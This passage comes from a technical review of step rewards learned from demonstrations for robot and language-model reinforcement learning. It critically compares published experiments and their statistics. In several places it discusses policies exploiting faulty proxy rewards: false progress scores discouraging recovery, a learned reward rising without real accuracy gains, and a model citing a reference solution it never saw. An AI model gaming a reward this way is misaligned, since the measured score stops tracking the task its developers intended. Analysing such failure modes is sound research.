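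Robo-Dopamine has an optional check that gives an update less weight when its own progress estimates disagree. If the estimate from the start of the task is 0.58 and the one from the goal is 0.62, the setting used in simulation gives the update a weight of 0.91. If they are 0.5 and 0.7, the weight falls to 0.11, and the progress score barely changes. The check cannot detect an error that both estimates share, and Tan and colleagues report no comparison of results with and without it.

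*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) keeps training the progress model while the policy learns. It pushes the model's predictions towards zero on the policy's own states and towards the time-based labels on expert videos. This should lower false scores early in training. But as the policy improves, its states become more like the expert's, and the two training signals conflict. A GAIL discriminator has a similar problem when the learner becomes hard to distinguish from the demonstrator.

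Another solution is to train the model on examples of failure. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) generate failures in a simulator by changing robot movements that would otherwise succeed. They offset the gripper so that it closes on air, turn off collision avoidance, or rotate the arm while it carries an object until the object falls. The progress label rises until the mistake and then declines. In some episodes the robot collides with something but recovers and finishes the task, so the label rises again.

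The complete dataset has about 27,000 episodes, including recordings from other sources. Including failures in the training data reduced the model's average error in predicting progress by 38%, from 0.131 to 0.081, on a test set labelled by the same rules. On real recordings, the full model's error was 0.259. Fang and colleagues did not train policies with the model trained without failures, so the experiment does not show how much exploitation the extra data prevents.

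### Results from training on hardware

The RARM hardware experiments provide the most direct comparison with a sparse reward. They used π₀, a pretrained network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The network stayed fixed, and the learner adjusted the random noise that π₀ uses as a starting point for each movement. The table gives the number of successes in 30 evaluation trials before training and after 90 practice attempts.

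| Task | Before training | Success reward only | RoboMeter | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Hand an object from one arm to the other | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM also needed less practice than the success reward. After 60 attempts, it matched or beat the success reward's 90-attempt results on every task, and in the hand-over task it matched them after only 30. For shirt folding, 90 attempts of 50 seconds each amount to 75 minutes of movement. The reference for each task was a successful attempt by the untrained π₀ policy. That policy folded the shirt in 2 of 30 attempts, so getting a reference for that task would take about 15 tries.

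The differences for the eraser are small enough to be due to chance, but the difference for the shirt is far too large for that. Yang, Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs on the robot, so the 30 trials measure how well each trained policy performs but not how much performance varies between training runs.

A progress reward can be worse than none. On the hand-over task, RoboMeter performed worse than the success reward after 30, 60 and 90 attempts. The researchers attribute this to unreliable progress estimates, but they do not show whether the policy learned to exploit specific false scores or received too much noise.

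Tan and colleagues trained robots on eight tasks, including inserting a block, completing a circuit and folding a towel. Using the same type of learning algorithm, the robots averaged 95.2% success with Robo-Dopamine and 68.0% with a sparse reward. They reached 80% of their final success rate after 150 attempts with Robo-Dopamine and 183 with the sparse reward. This comparison understates the saving, because the robots had reached 76% success in the first case and 54% in the second. In ten simulated tasks, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0% with Robo-Dopamine and 79.9% with the sparse reward, and Robo-Dopamine needed 395 attempts instead of 560.

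The paper reports 58 successes in 60 trials across three of the tasks, with 20 trials each, but does not give the number of trials behind the eight-task averages. Besides the single demonstration that adapts the reward model, people provide another 20 to 30 demonstrations to start the policy, and an operator corrects unsafe movements during training.

A more serious concern is that the task reward itself depends on estimated progress. To avoid constant human supervision, the program gives the robot the full reward of 1 whenever the estimate reaches 0.95, even if the robot has not completed the task. Potential-based shaping then preserves the policy that is best under this faulty definition of success.

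Fang and colleagues tested DenseReward on two real tasks, again with π₀, and evaluated each policy in ten trials. After about 20 practice attempts at stacking cups, the policy succeeded in 8 of the ten trials with DenseReward and 6 without it. After about 10 practice attempts at putting a ball in a basket, it succeeded in 7 with DenseReward and 4 without it. With so few trials, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

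Their reward at each decision is the progress score minus 1, except on the decision that completes the task, when the 1 is not subtracted. The robot therefore gains nothing by waiting, but a false high score can still discourage recovery. Suppose a robot has 20 decisions left and is in a wrong state with a score of 0.95. Without discounting, staying there gives a total reward of −1. If going back means passing through states that score 0.3, recovery is worthwhile only if it takes at most two such decisions before the one that completes the task. If the wrong state had an accurate score of 0.3, staying would give −14, and the robot should try to recover even if it needed all the remaining time.

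Zhang and colleagues tested Dream2Reward on robot hardware using a fixed dataset, with no further practice. For each of four tasks, they combined 50 human demonstrations with 50 attempts by a policy trained on those demonstrations. Each reward model labelled this data, and a value function trained on the labels then guided the policy. In 200 trials, 50 per task, the original policy succeeded 34 times, compared with 45 when guided using Robo-Dopamine, 56 using RoboMeter and 69 using Dream2Reward. Dream2Reward clearly improved on the original policy, but its advantage over RoboMeter could be due to chance. The experiment did not include a value function trained on task success alone, so it does not show that step rewards were necessary.

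### Asking only whether the task is complete

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, argue for using vision-language models to detect success and another method to estimate progress. These models learn to answer questions about images, so they are better suited to answering "is the tap closed?" than to giving a precise number. Used this way, they also need no further training, so researchers can use the strongest proprietary models. HIL-SERL, a robot-learning system with human corrections, already uses a small trained classifier to detect success.

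A yes-or-no reward gives no credit for an attempt that only looks nearly complete, which removes most of the ways to gain reward from false progress. But a failed attempt can still be mistaken for a success, and the reward is sparse again.

Liu and colleagues' method, VLMeg, adds step rewards to a vision-language model's judgment of success. At the start of each attempt, a video model generates a video of the task being completed from the current scene. The robot earns a reward at each step for following that video, in both the order of events and the appearance of individual frames. If any frame of the attempt comes close enough to the end of the video, the program shows the closest one to the vision-language model, along with the starting image and an image of the completed task, and asks whether the task was completed. Liu and colleagues report better results than other rewards based on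 vision-language models on 12 simulated tasks and three tasks with a real arm, without using any true success signal in training.

In a test on closing a tap, the detector was right 100% of the time with reference images and 42% without them. It also worked perfectly on images where the robot arm was in nearly the same position as in the expert's recording. When the arm was somewhere else, it labelled 20% of both successes and failures as successes, so it could not tell them apart. VLMeg avoids such images by choosing the frame most similar to the generated video. As a result, a robot that closes the tap in an unfamiliar way may never receive the success reward.

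## Language-model experiments with step rewards from expert solutions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the problem plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token or, in some methods, the next whole step of the solution. Each action extends the text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. The demonstration is a written solution, and the task reward is usually an *outcome reward* of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

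Episodes can be very long. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language-model training, Zhang (2026) puts typical solutions at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to over 30,000 for hard competition problems. In one software-repair set-up, agents averaged about 64 rounds of interaction and 131,000 tokens per task.

### When every attempt fails

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. If attempt i earns a reward of rᵢ, its advantage is

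Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

The update makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with the same kind of limit on each change as in PPO.

If one of eight attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage, so when one mistake makes a ten-step solution fail, training discourages the nine good steps as much as the mistake. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts.

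If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, however close some attempts came. This usually happens on hard problems. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, all eight fail 92% of the time. A common remedy, *dynamic sampling*, discards problems on which the attempts all fail or all succeed and draws others until the batch is full. This avoids wasted updates, but the model still learns nothing from the problems it cannot solve.

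### Rewarding overlap with the expert's next step

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, get a signal from such problems by splitting each expert solution into steps. A solution with N steps becomes N − 1 exercises. In exercise k, the model sees the problem and the expert's first k − 1 steps, thinks for as long as it likes, and then writes its own version of step k. The reward ignores the thinking and measures how much of the step's text matches the expert's:

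R = 2M/T,

where T is the combined length of the two steps and M is the length of the text they share. To compute M, a standard Python routine finds the longest unbroken run that occurs in both steps, then looks for further matches to the left and right of it. R is 1 for identical steps and 0 for steps with nothing in common, and an answer in the wrong format earns −1. Different attempts usually overlap with the expert's step by different amounts, so GRPO can learn even when none of them is right.

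Suppose the problem is to solve 3x + 5 = 20 and the expert's step is "3x = 15 so x = 5". If each word, number or symbol counts as one element, and 3x also counts as one, this step has seven elements. The table shows the reward for three possible steps.

| Model's step | Correct? | M | T | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x = 15 so x = 4 | No | 6 | 14 | 0.86 |
| x = 5 because 3x = 15 | Yes | 3 | 14 | 0.43 |
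| x = ( 20 − 5 ) / 3 = 5 | Yes | 3 | 18 | 0.33 |

The second step contains both of the expert's equations, but in the opposite order, so the routine can match only one of them. If these three steps formed a GRPO group, only the incorrect step would have a positive advantage. The formula can therefore penalise valid solutions for differing from the expert's. Deng and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

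Each exercise is an episode with a single decision, so there is no credit to assign between steps. The model also always starts from the expert's steps and never has to continue from its own mistakes, so it is prone to the same drift as imitation learning.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1, a much larger model. The table gives the average of seven scores on four sets of mathematics problems.

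| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitating the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Outcome reward | 24.5 |
| Similarity of the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity of each step | 27.6 |
| Similarity of each step, then outcome reward | 28.3 |

The outcome reward did not improve the model, as expected from the zero-signal problem, and imitation made it much worse. The paper's average for step similarity seems to be a mistake, because the seven scores behind it average 26.9. With that average, step similarity leads whole-solution similarity by 1.0 points instead of 1.7. It leads R3, which restarts the model partway through expert solutions and rewards only the final answer, by 0.3 points instead of 1.0.

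Some of the individual scores are based on very few problems. On the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, Deng and colleagues report 16.7% for step similarity and 13.3% for R3, a difference of five correct answers to four. When they averaged over 32 attempts per problem, the scores were 13.2% and 10.0%. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in sampling answers, but the scores still depend on which 30 problems are in the test.

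The gain also depended on a version of dynamic sampling that drops exercises whose attempts earn nearly equal rewards. Without it, the model trained on step similarity averaged 24.7, about the same as the untrained model. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 19.5 when trained on step similarity and then on the outcome reward, compared with 17.7 when trained on the outcome reward alone and 16.4 when untrained.

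In a second experiment, the model repaired faults in real software. Each step is a command, such as a search through the files, and the reward compares the model's command with the expert's. Deng and colleagues split 5,000 successful trajectories by the expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into 134,000 exercises. The trained 7-billion-parameter model fixed 8.6% of the faults in a standard test, compared with 3.2% for the untrained model and 4.2% for SWE-Gym-7B, a fine-tuned version of the same model. When the test supplied the files that needed changing, the rates were 14.8%, 5.8% and 8.4%, respectively. The improvement over the untrained model is clear, but the comparison with SWE-Gym-7B is less informative about the reward because another group fine-tuned that model on different data.

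### Reading a reward out of a fine-tuned model

A model fine-tuned to imitate experts already provides a number for every token, namely the probability it gives that token. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that this kind of fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The probabilities therefore contain an implied reward r. Without discounting,

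log π_SFT(a|s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model, s′ is the text after token a, and V is the value function that goes with r. The difference V(s′) − V(s) is potential-based shaping, so using the log-probability as a reward leaves the best policies under r unchanged. But r is only a reward that would explain the demonstrations, and nothing guarantees that it matches the task reward.

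Used directly, the log-probability also favours short answers because, like the log D reward in control tasks, it is never positive. If each token has a probability of 0.8, an answer of five tokens earns −1.1 and one of 20 tokens earns −4.5. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model from halfway through fine-tuning:

r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s).

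A token whose probability rose from 0.4 to 0.8 in the second half of fine-tuning receives a reward of 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.4 to 0.2 receives −0.69. The subtraction also removes the reward implied by the halfway copy, so the shaping argument no longer applies to the remaining reward.

They fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 instruction-following demonstrations, then trained them further with this reward. GPT-4o, as judge, chose the further-trained models' answers over those of the fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons. Without the subtraction, the rate fell to between 40% and 51%.

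Another comparison changed only the timing of the reward, giving the sum of the same token rewards at the end of the answer. This version had a lower win rate than the token-by-token version in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 14 points for one model and at most 6 for the other three. With the simple policy-gradient method used here, both versions push the policy in the same direction on average, because a token cannot affect rewards that came before it. Giving rewards token by token removes the noise from those earlier rewards. The experiment measured a judge's preferences, so it provides little evidence on whether the reward would improve mathematical accuracy.

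### Critics that learn from expert solutions

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the discriminators that supply resemblance rewards in control tasks. In their method, R-AIRL, a critic reads the solution and estimates the probability D that each token belongs to good reasoning. The reward for the token is

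log D − log(1 − D).

Training the critic in the obvious way, by labelling expert text as good and the model's text as bad, can teach it to recognise the expert's style. With a 3-billion-parameter model and grade-school mathematics problems, the resulting rewards had a correlation of only 0.18 with correctness, and the trained model solved 31% of the test problems.

Fanconi and colleagues therefore also label the model's own solutions good if they reach the expert's answer and bad if they don't. This raised the correlation to 0.47 and accuracy to 56%. Adding expert solutions with planted errors to the bad examples raised the correlation to 0.54 and made the critic less sensitive to formatting, but accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. So most of the accuracy gain came from comparing final answers, which is close to using an outcome reward.

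They also varied how often the critic gave a score. The table shows accuracy on the grade-school problems for three larger models.

| Training signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% |
| Critic scores every token | 38.4% | 64.6% | 89.6% |
| Critic scores every 15th token | 78.8% | 67.6% | 87.8% |
| Critic scores only the last token | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
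| True outcome reward | 89.0% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

Scoring only the last token worked best for all three models, and scoring every token worked very badly for one of them. The true outcome reward beat every version of the critic here and on two other sets of questions, one medical and one covering many subjects. On the latter, Fanconi and colleagues found that the learned reward could rise during training without a lasting gain in accuracy, and that this happened more often when the critic scored more tokens. They attribute this to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which add up to a noisier reward.

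R-AIRL averages the token rewards over the whole solution before applying GRPO, so all the tokens in a solution still share one advantage, and the experiment does not test whether token rewards improve credit assignment. Even a perfect potential would be of little use here. Without discounting, potential-based rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) for every attempt at the same problem, and GRPO removes this constant when it subtracts the group's mean. Dividing the sum by the solution's length would only reward longer or shorter solutions. To benefit from a potential, an algorithm has to credit each token only with the rewards that follow it.

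A critic can also help locate errors and still be a poor training signal. The critic that scored every token for Qwen2.5-7B found the position of a planted error to within one token 48% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Training with the same type of critic produced the 38.4% in the table. The planted errors were changed numbers and operators, much like those in the critic's training data, so natural mistakes may be harder to find. Zhang treats such critics as proxies until someone checks them against a more direct measure, such as sampling many continuations from before and after a step to see whether the step changed how often they succeed.

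### Adding a small step reward to the outcome reward

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, combine a learned step reward with the outcome reward instead of replacing it. Their reward model maximises

average of r(τ) over expert solutions − log{average of exp[r(τ)]/π(τ) over the model's solutions},

where r(τ) is the total reward for solution τ and π(τ) is the probability that the model writes it. The first term raises the reward for expert solutions. The second lowers it for the model's solutions, especially those with a high reward for how likely they are. As in R-AIRL, the model's correct solutions count as expert ones, so only failures appear in the second term.

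The experiments used 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 programming problems, each with four solutions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The policy learned from the outcome reward plus 0.05 or 0.1 times the step reward. The training algorithm was RLOO, which is closely related to GRPO. RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others, so it has the same zero-signal problem.

| Model and subject | Outcome reward | Outcome and step rewards |
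|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, mathematics | 31.7 | 33.5 |
| 3 billion parameters, programming | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| 4 billion parameters, mathematics | 38.4 | 41.6 |
| 4 billion parameters, programming | 35.5 | 39.8 |

These scores come from one answer per problem. For the smaller model, about three quarters of the gain in mathematics comes from solving three AIME problems out of 30 instead of one. When Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem, the gains in mathematics shrank to 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger. Training with the step reward also took about 1.4 times as long.

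Their evidence on exploration is more direct. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model only on problems it had failed to solve. Accuracy stayed low for a long time with the outcome reward, but began to rise early and ended higher with the learned reward. On such problems, group-based training has nothing to learn from the outcome reward, and the reward derived from expert solutions supplied the missing signal.

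Wu and colleagues took several precautions against exploitation. When training the reward model, they averaged the step rewards over a solution's tokens to reduce the effect of length alone. When they trained a new policy on the learned reward without any outcome reward, they added a penalty for answers in the wrong format. They also counted the model's correct solutions as expert ones. Without this, the smaller model averaged 31.7 in mathematics, the same as with the outcome reward alone.

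### A critic that judges whole answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, which also learns a reward from demonstrations but gives no step rewards. A critic reasons about the expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The model receives a reward of 1 if the critic picks its answer and a smaller reward for a tie. The same language model writes the answers and acts as the critic, and the critic is rewarded separately for identifying the expert's answer.

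This comparison can distinguish between attempts when none is fully correct, but every token in an attempt still gets the same credit. The method is meant for tasks such as writing poetry, where no program can check the answer. With GPT-5 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way won 25.0% of comparisons with expert poems, while the best alternative won 5.9%.

In mathematics, training with RARO's learned critic improved the model less than training with a true check of the answers. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 44.2% of the problems, compared with 57.5% after training with RARO and 66.2% after training with the true check. The critic therefore produced about 60% of the gain that the true check did.

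Like the step-level critics, RARO needed several measures to keep training stable. With all of them in place, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 41.3% accuracy. Cai and colleagues removed the measures one at a time. Accuracy fell to 35.4% when the critic was no longer trained on old answers, to 36.9% when it judged answers singly instead of in pairs, and to 38.6% when it could not declare a tie.

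### Showing the model the reference solution

Token rewards can also come from the model itself, with access to extra information. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the model attempts a problem, and a second copy that is given a reference solution computes the probability it would have assigned to each token in the attempt. Training then moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's.

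In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy with this method peaked within 10 to 20 training steps and then fell. Meanwhile, the model increasingly referred to a solution it did not have access to. In one answer, it rejected its own calculation because "the reference solution says" otherwise.

They explain this by splitting the training loss into two parts:

loss = ideal loss + I(Y; R | X),

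where I(Y; R | X) measures how much the next token Y depends on the reference solution R, given the problem and the text so far. The model can reduce the ideal loss by matching the second copy's predictions averaged over all possible references. It cannot reduce the other part without seeing the reference. Each update nevertheless pulls it towards the predictions for one particular reference, and it can follow only by memorising links between problems and their solutions.

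Their alternative, RLSD, lets the outcome reward decide whether to encourage or discourage an attempt, and uses the reference only to adjust how strongly. Let P_S be the probability of a token without the reference, P_T its probability with the reference, and A the attempt's GRPO advantage. The token's weight is

w = P_T/P_S if A is positive, and P_S/P_T if A is negative,

and its own advantage is

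A × [(1 − λ) + λ × (w limited to between 0.8 and 1.2)].

Suppose seeing the reference raises a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. In a successful attempt, w is 1.6, which the limit cuts to 1.2. With λ = 0.5, the token gets 1.1 times the usual credit. In a failed attempt, w is 0.625, which the limit raises to 0.8, so the token gets 0.9 times the usual blame. The weight is always positive, so training never encourages a token in a failed attempt.

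In the experiments, λ started at 0.5 and fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 training steps. The reference could therefore change a token's credit by at most 10%, and it had no effect after step 50. Weights that depend on the reference still change the direction of the combined update, so Yang and colleagues' description of RLSD as immune to leakage is a little too strong. However, the limit on credit changes and the decay of λ keep this influence small.

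They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems with images and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.5% |
| GRPO and self-distillation combined | 52.9% |
| GRPO | 53.9% |
| RLSD | 56.2% |

RLSD after 200 steps also beat GRPO after 400. This is a large benefit from a small, temporary change in credit, so it needs confirmation from repeated training runs. It is also only indirect evidence for using written solutions, because RLSD used just the correct final answer, whereas self-distillation used full solutions by a model with 235 billion parameters.

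RLSD does not solve the zero-signal problem either. When every attempt fails, A is zero for all of them, so multiplying it by a weight still gives zero. Step similarity and learned critics can still distinguish between failed attempts, but they do so by sometimes rewarding a wrong one.

### Finishing with the outcome reward

RLSD and the method behind Deng and colleagues' best result both end with a phase of training on the outcome reward alone. In this phase, the model is no longer rewarded for matching the expert's wording or scoring well with a critic. It also writes complete solutions, so it has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. This phase raised the average score of Deng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model from 26.9 to 28.3.

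A final training phase does not necessarily make up for a poor first one. When Deng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on short versions of the expert solutions and then used the outcome reward, it averaged 17.4, compared with 24.5 for the outcome reward alone. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in mathematics, where starting with fine-tuning lowered the smaller model's average from 31.7 to 25.7 and the larger model's from 38.4 to 34.7.

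One likely reason is that GRPO and RLOO can only reinforce methods the model still tries. Suppose a valid method appears in 20% of attempts before training, and rewards for copying the expert reduce this to 0.5%. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes the method falls from 83% to 4%, so training would rarely reinforce it even though it earns the outcome reward. Step rewards should therefore be weak or brief enough to leave some variety in the attempts. None of these experiments measured how often the model still tried valid alternatives to the expert's method.

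### Small models with stronger teachers

The models trained in these experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and in most of the experiments a much stronger model had written the solutions. The strongest current models have no stronger model to learn from, so their demonstrations would have to come from people, from their own rare successes, or from a system that uses more computation on each problem. Few written solutions are likely to exist for the problems on which all of these models' attempts fail.

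A stronger model may also know more valid ways to solve a problem, which would make similarity to a single solution a worse measure of quality, but it might be a better critic. RARO's results at three model sizes don't show how these effects balance. From 1.5 to 3 to 7 billion parameters, its lead over the best alternative without a true check grew from 3.6 to 6.0 to 8.2 points. It trailed training with a true check by 9.6, 6.7 and 8.7 points, with no clear trend.

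## Comparisons with other uses of the same demonstrations

A step reward is worth computing only if it improves on what the same demonstrations can achieve with the task reward unchanged. In *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skills*, Pertsch, Lee and colleagues sort earlier methods into those that copy the demonstrations, those that replay them from memory and those that extract a reward from them. A learner can also restart its attempts from points along a demonstration.

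### Replaying recorded steps

Many algorithms store past steps in a replay memory and train on samples from it. Adding a successful demonstration to this memory gives the learner a reward to train on before its own first success. On the ten-position lock, a Q-learner with a learning rate of 1 can replay one perfect recording backwards. After ten updates, before the learner has attempted the lock itself, every recorded press has a higher value than its alternatives.

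Neural networks make this less reliable, because the recording never shows what the other actions lead to and the network may overrate them. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2018) introduced DQfD, which first trains on the demonstrations alone and adds the loss

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E),

where a_E is the demonstrator's action and m(a) is a fixed margin for every other action and 0 for a_E. The loss disappears only when the recorded action leads by the full margin. With a margin of 0.8, a recorded action valued at 0.5 and an alternative at 0.4 give a loss of 0.7. The learner then starts acting, but the demonstrations stay in its memory and keep their margin loss, so DQfD also copies to some extent.

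DDPGfD (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) extended demonstration replay to robots with continuous actions and dropped the margin loss. It replays surprising steps more often and mixes one-step updates with longer ones, which spread a sparse reward to earlier steps faster.

RLPD (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) takes half of every training batch from earlier data and half from the learner's own experience. With uniform sampling from a memory of 100,000 steps, twenty demonstrations of 100 steps each would make up only 2% of a batch on average. RLPD also applies layer normalisation to its value networks, which limits how much they overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions.

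### Starting from a copied policy

A learner can also clone the demonstrator and then improve the clone by reinforcement learning. But the value network starts untrained, so its first estimates may move the policy away from useful behaviour. DAPG therefore adds an imitation term to the policy updates and reduces that term's weight over time, much as LOGO shrinks its trust region.

Residual reinforcement learning keeps the clone fixed and learns a correction to its actions. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested this method on a simulated arm and hand and found that it adapted to unseen conditions more flexibly than cloning or fine-tuning the clone. In IBRL, the clone and the learner each propose an action, and the one with the higher estimated value is used.

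A policy that copies demonstrations drifts once it leaves the recorded path, so Pertsch and colleagues use a discriminator to detect whether a state resembles the demonstrations. If it does, they pull the policy towards the demonstrated skills. Otherwise, they pull it towards skills learned from a large dataset of other tasks. They also reward the learner for reaching demonstrated states, so their method combines copying with a resemblance reward.

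### Restarting along a recording

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used one recording of a human playing an Atari game in which rewards are far apart. At first, they started training attempts from a saved state near the end of the recording. Once the learner matched the demonstrator's remaining score in at least a fifth of its attempts, they moved the starting point back. The learner's only reward was the game's score. It never copied the recorded actions, and it eventually reached 74,500 points.

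On the lock, suppose the recording shows the state after each press but not the action, so the learner cannot copy it. The learner starts with nine positions already right and needs at most four attempts to find the last press. It then starts with eight right. It already knows how to finish after a correct ninth press, so any failure means the ninth press was wrong, and it again needs at most four attempts. All ten positions take at most 40 attempts, or 25 on average, instead of up to 1,048,576.

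The restart points have to be close together. If they are n presses apart, the learner must search 4ⁿ combinations at each stage, so it needs at most (10/n) × 4ⁿ attempts in total. That is 80 attempts if the points are two presses apart and 2,048 if they are five apart.

R3 (Xi et al., 2024) applies this idea to language models. The model first completes nearly finished solutions, then starts from progressively earlier points, and receives a reward only for its final answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, R3 beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 4.1 points on eight reasoning tasks. Restoring a state is trivial here because the program only has to supply the text up to that point.

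### Sparse rewards and human corrections on real robots

The strongest case for leaving the reward sparse comes from HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. A classifier, typically trained on 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, detects from camera images whether the task is complete. The learner uses RLPD with 20 to 30 demonstrations. An operator takes over when the robot gets stuck, and the program stores these corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience.

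The robot succeeded in all 100 trials on each of 12 tasks, including fitting a memory card and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for every task except fitting a timing belt, which took 6 hours. Imitation learning with a comparable or larger amount of human data had an average success rate of 49.7%, and its policies took an average of 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 seconds for reinforcement learning.

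On three of the tasks, Luo and colleagues also tested other uses of demonstrations, with 200 recordings per task. The table gives success rates.

| Method | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replay of 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| DAPG | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| Residual learning | 0% | 0% | 97% |
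| IBRL | 75% | 0% | 95% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Replay was enough for flipping, but the dashboard task required corrections, so the operator did part of the exploration that a step reward is meant to make easier. Luo and colleagues attribute the failures of residual learning and IBRL to weak clones, but the results only partly fit this explanation. A plain clone succeeded more often on the dashboard (35% of trials) than on the memory card (12%), yet both methods scored 0% on the dashboard and IBRL reached 75% on the memory card. The experiments included no step reward, so they show that these tasks can be learned without one when an operator is available, but not whether one would save time.

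HIL-SERL did much worse in *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On five other robot tasks, again with 20 demonstrations, it succeeded in 0% to 16.7% of trials. An imitation method that also used corrections beat it on every task, the reverse of the original result. Differences in tasks, operators, tuning and training time could all have contributed. The paper's new method, ReF-HIL, succeeded in 91.7% to 100% of trials, but these figures come from 60 trials of each final policy, not from repeated training runs.

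ReF-HIL shapes the value estimates instead of the reward. It learns a reference value I(s) from successful human experience and compares it with the main network's estimate B(s) for the same human-like action. The penalty is

[max(I(s) − B(s), 0)]²,

so it raises estimates that are too low but never lowers high ones. On a task that involved routing two cables, removing this part of the method cut success from 95.0% to 46.7%. The learned values thus gave early guidance about distant success, which is also the purpose of a good potential.

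ReF-HIL also confines the policy to actions near the human's, but lets it choose freely among them. With a permanent penalty for departing from the reference action, success on the cable task was 45% after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without it. Each version had only one training run, but the result agrees with the evidence from LOGO that guidance should weaken as the learner improves.

### Moving a robot back to the recording

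On a real workbench, a program can move the robot's arm but cannot restore the full state. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoSERL, which uses one demonstration to automate the operator's corrections. It compares the arm's position with a section of the recorded demonstration that moves forward over time. If the arm is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in that section and the point lies ahead, a motion planner brings the arm back to within 5 mm of it. If the arm gets stuck near the target, the program returns it to a safe point and replays part of the recording. The interventions stop after the robot succeeds in an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

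AutoSERL succeeded in 50 of 50 trials on each of six tasks. SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, replays demonstrations without corrections. With the same training time, it succeeded in 20 of 50 trials on one task, 6 on another and none on the remaining four. SERL had 20 demonstrations per task, but AutoSERL also stored its automatic corrections in memory as demonstration data, so the number of original recordings understates how much guidance AutoSERL received.

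HIL-SERL also succeeded 50 times out of 50 on every task, so its poor results in the ReF-HIL experiments look less like a general weakness. It needed between 6 and 70 minutes of training, and AutoSERL needed between 8 and 45. To learn to hang up a spoon, HIL-SERL needed 70 minutes and AutoSERL needed 35.

None of these six comparisons varied the starting position, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often simply replaying the demonstration would have succeeded. In a separate test, they moved the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm in each direction, and AutoSERL still did better than SERL. It also inserted the plug in 54 steps, compared with 99 in its demonstration.

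### Starting from part of a written solution

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used one restart point per problem instead of moving it back gradually. They selected mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. For each problem, they cut a written solution at evenly spaced points and kept the shortest opening from which the model could reach the right answer. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.

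Half of the training problems include one of these openings. The model receives a reward only for the final answer and never trains on the text of the opening. The table gives accuracy when the model has no opening to work from. HMMT is a mathematics competition that was not part of the training.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, at least one success in 16 | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
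|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Outcome reward | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
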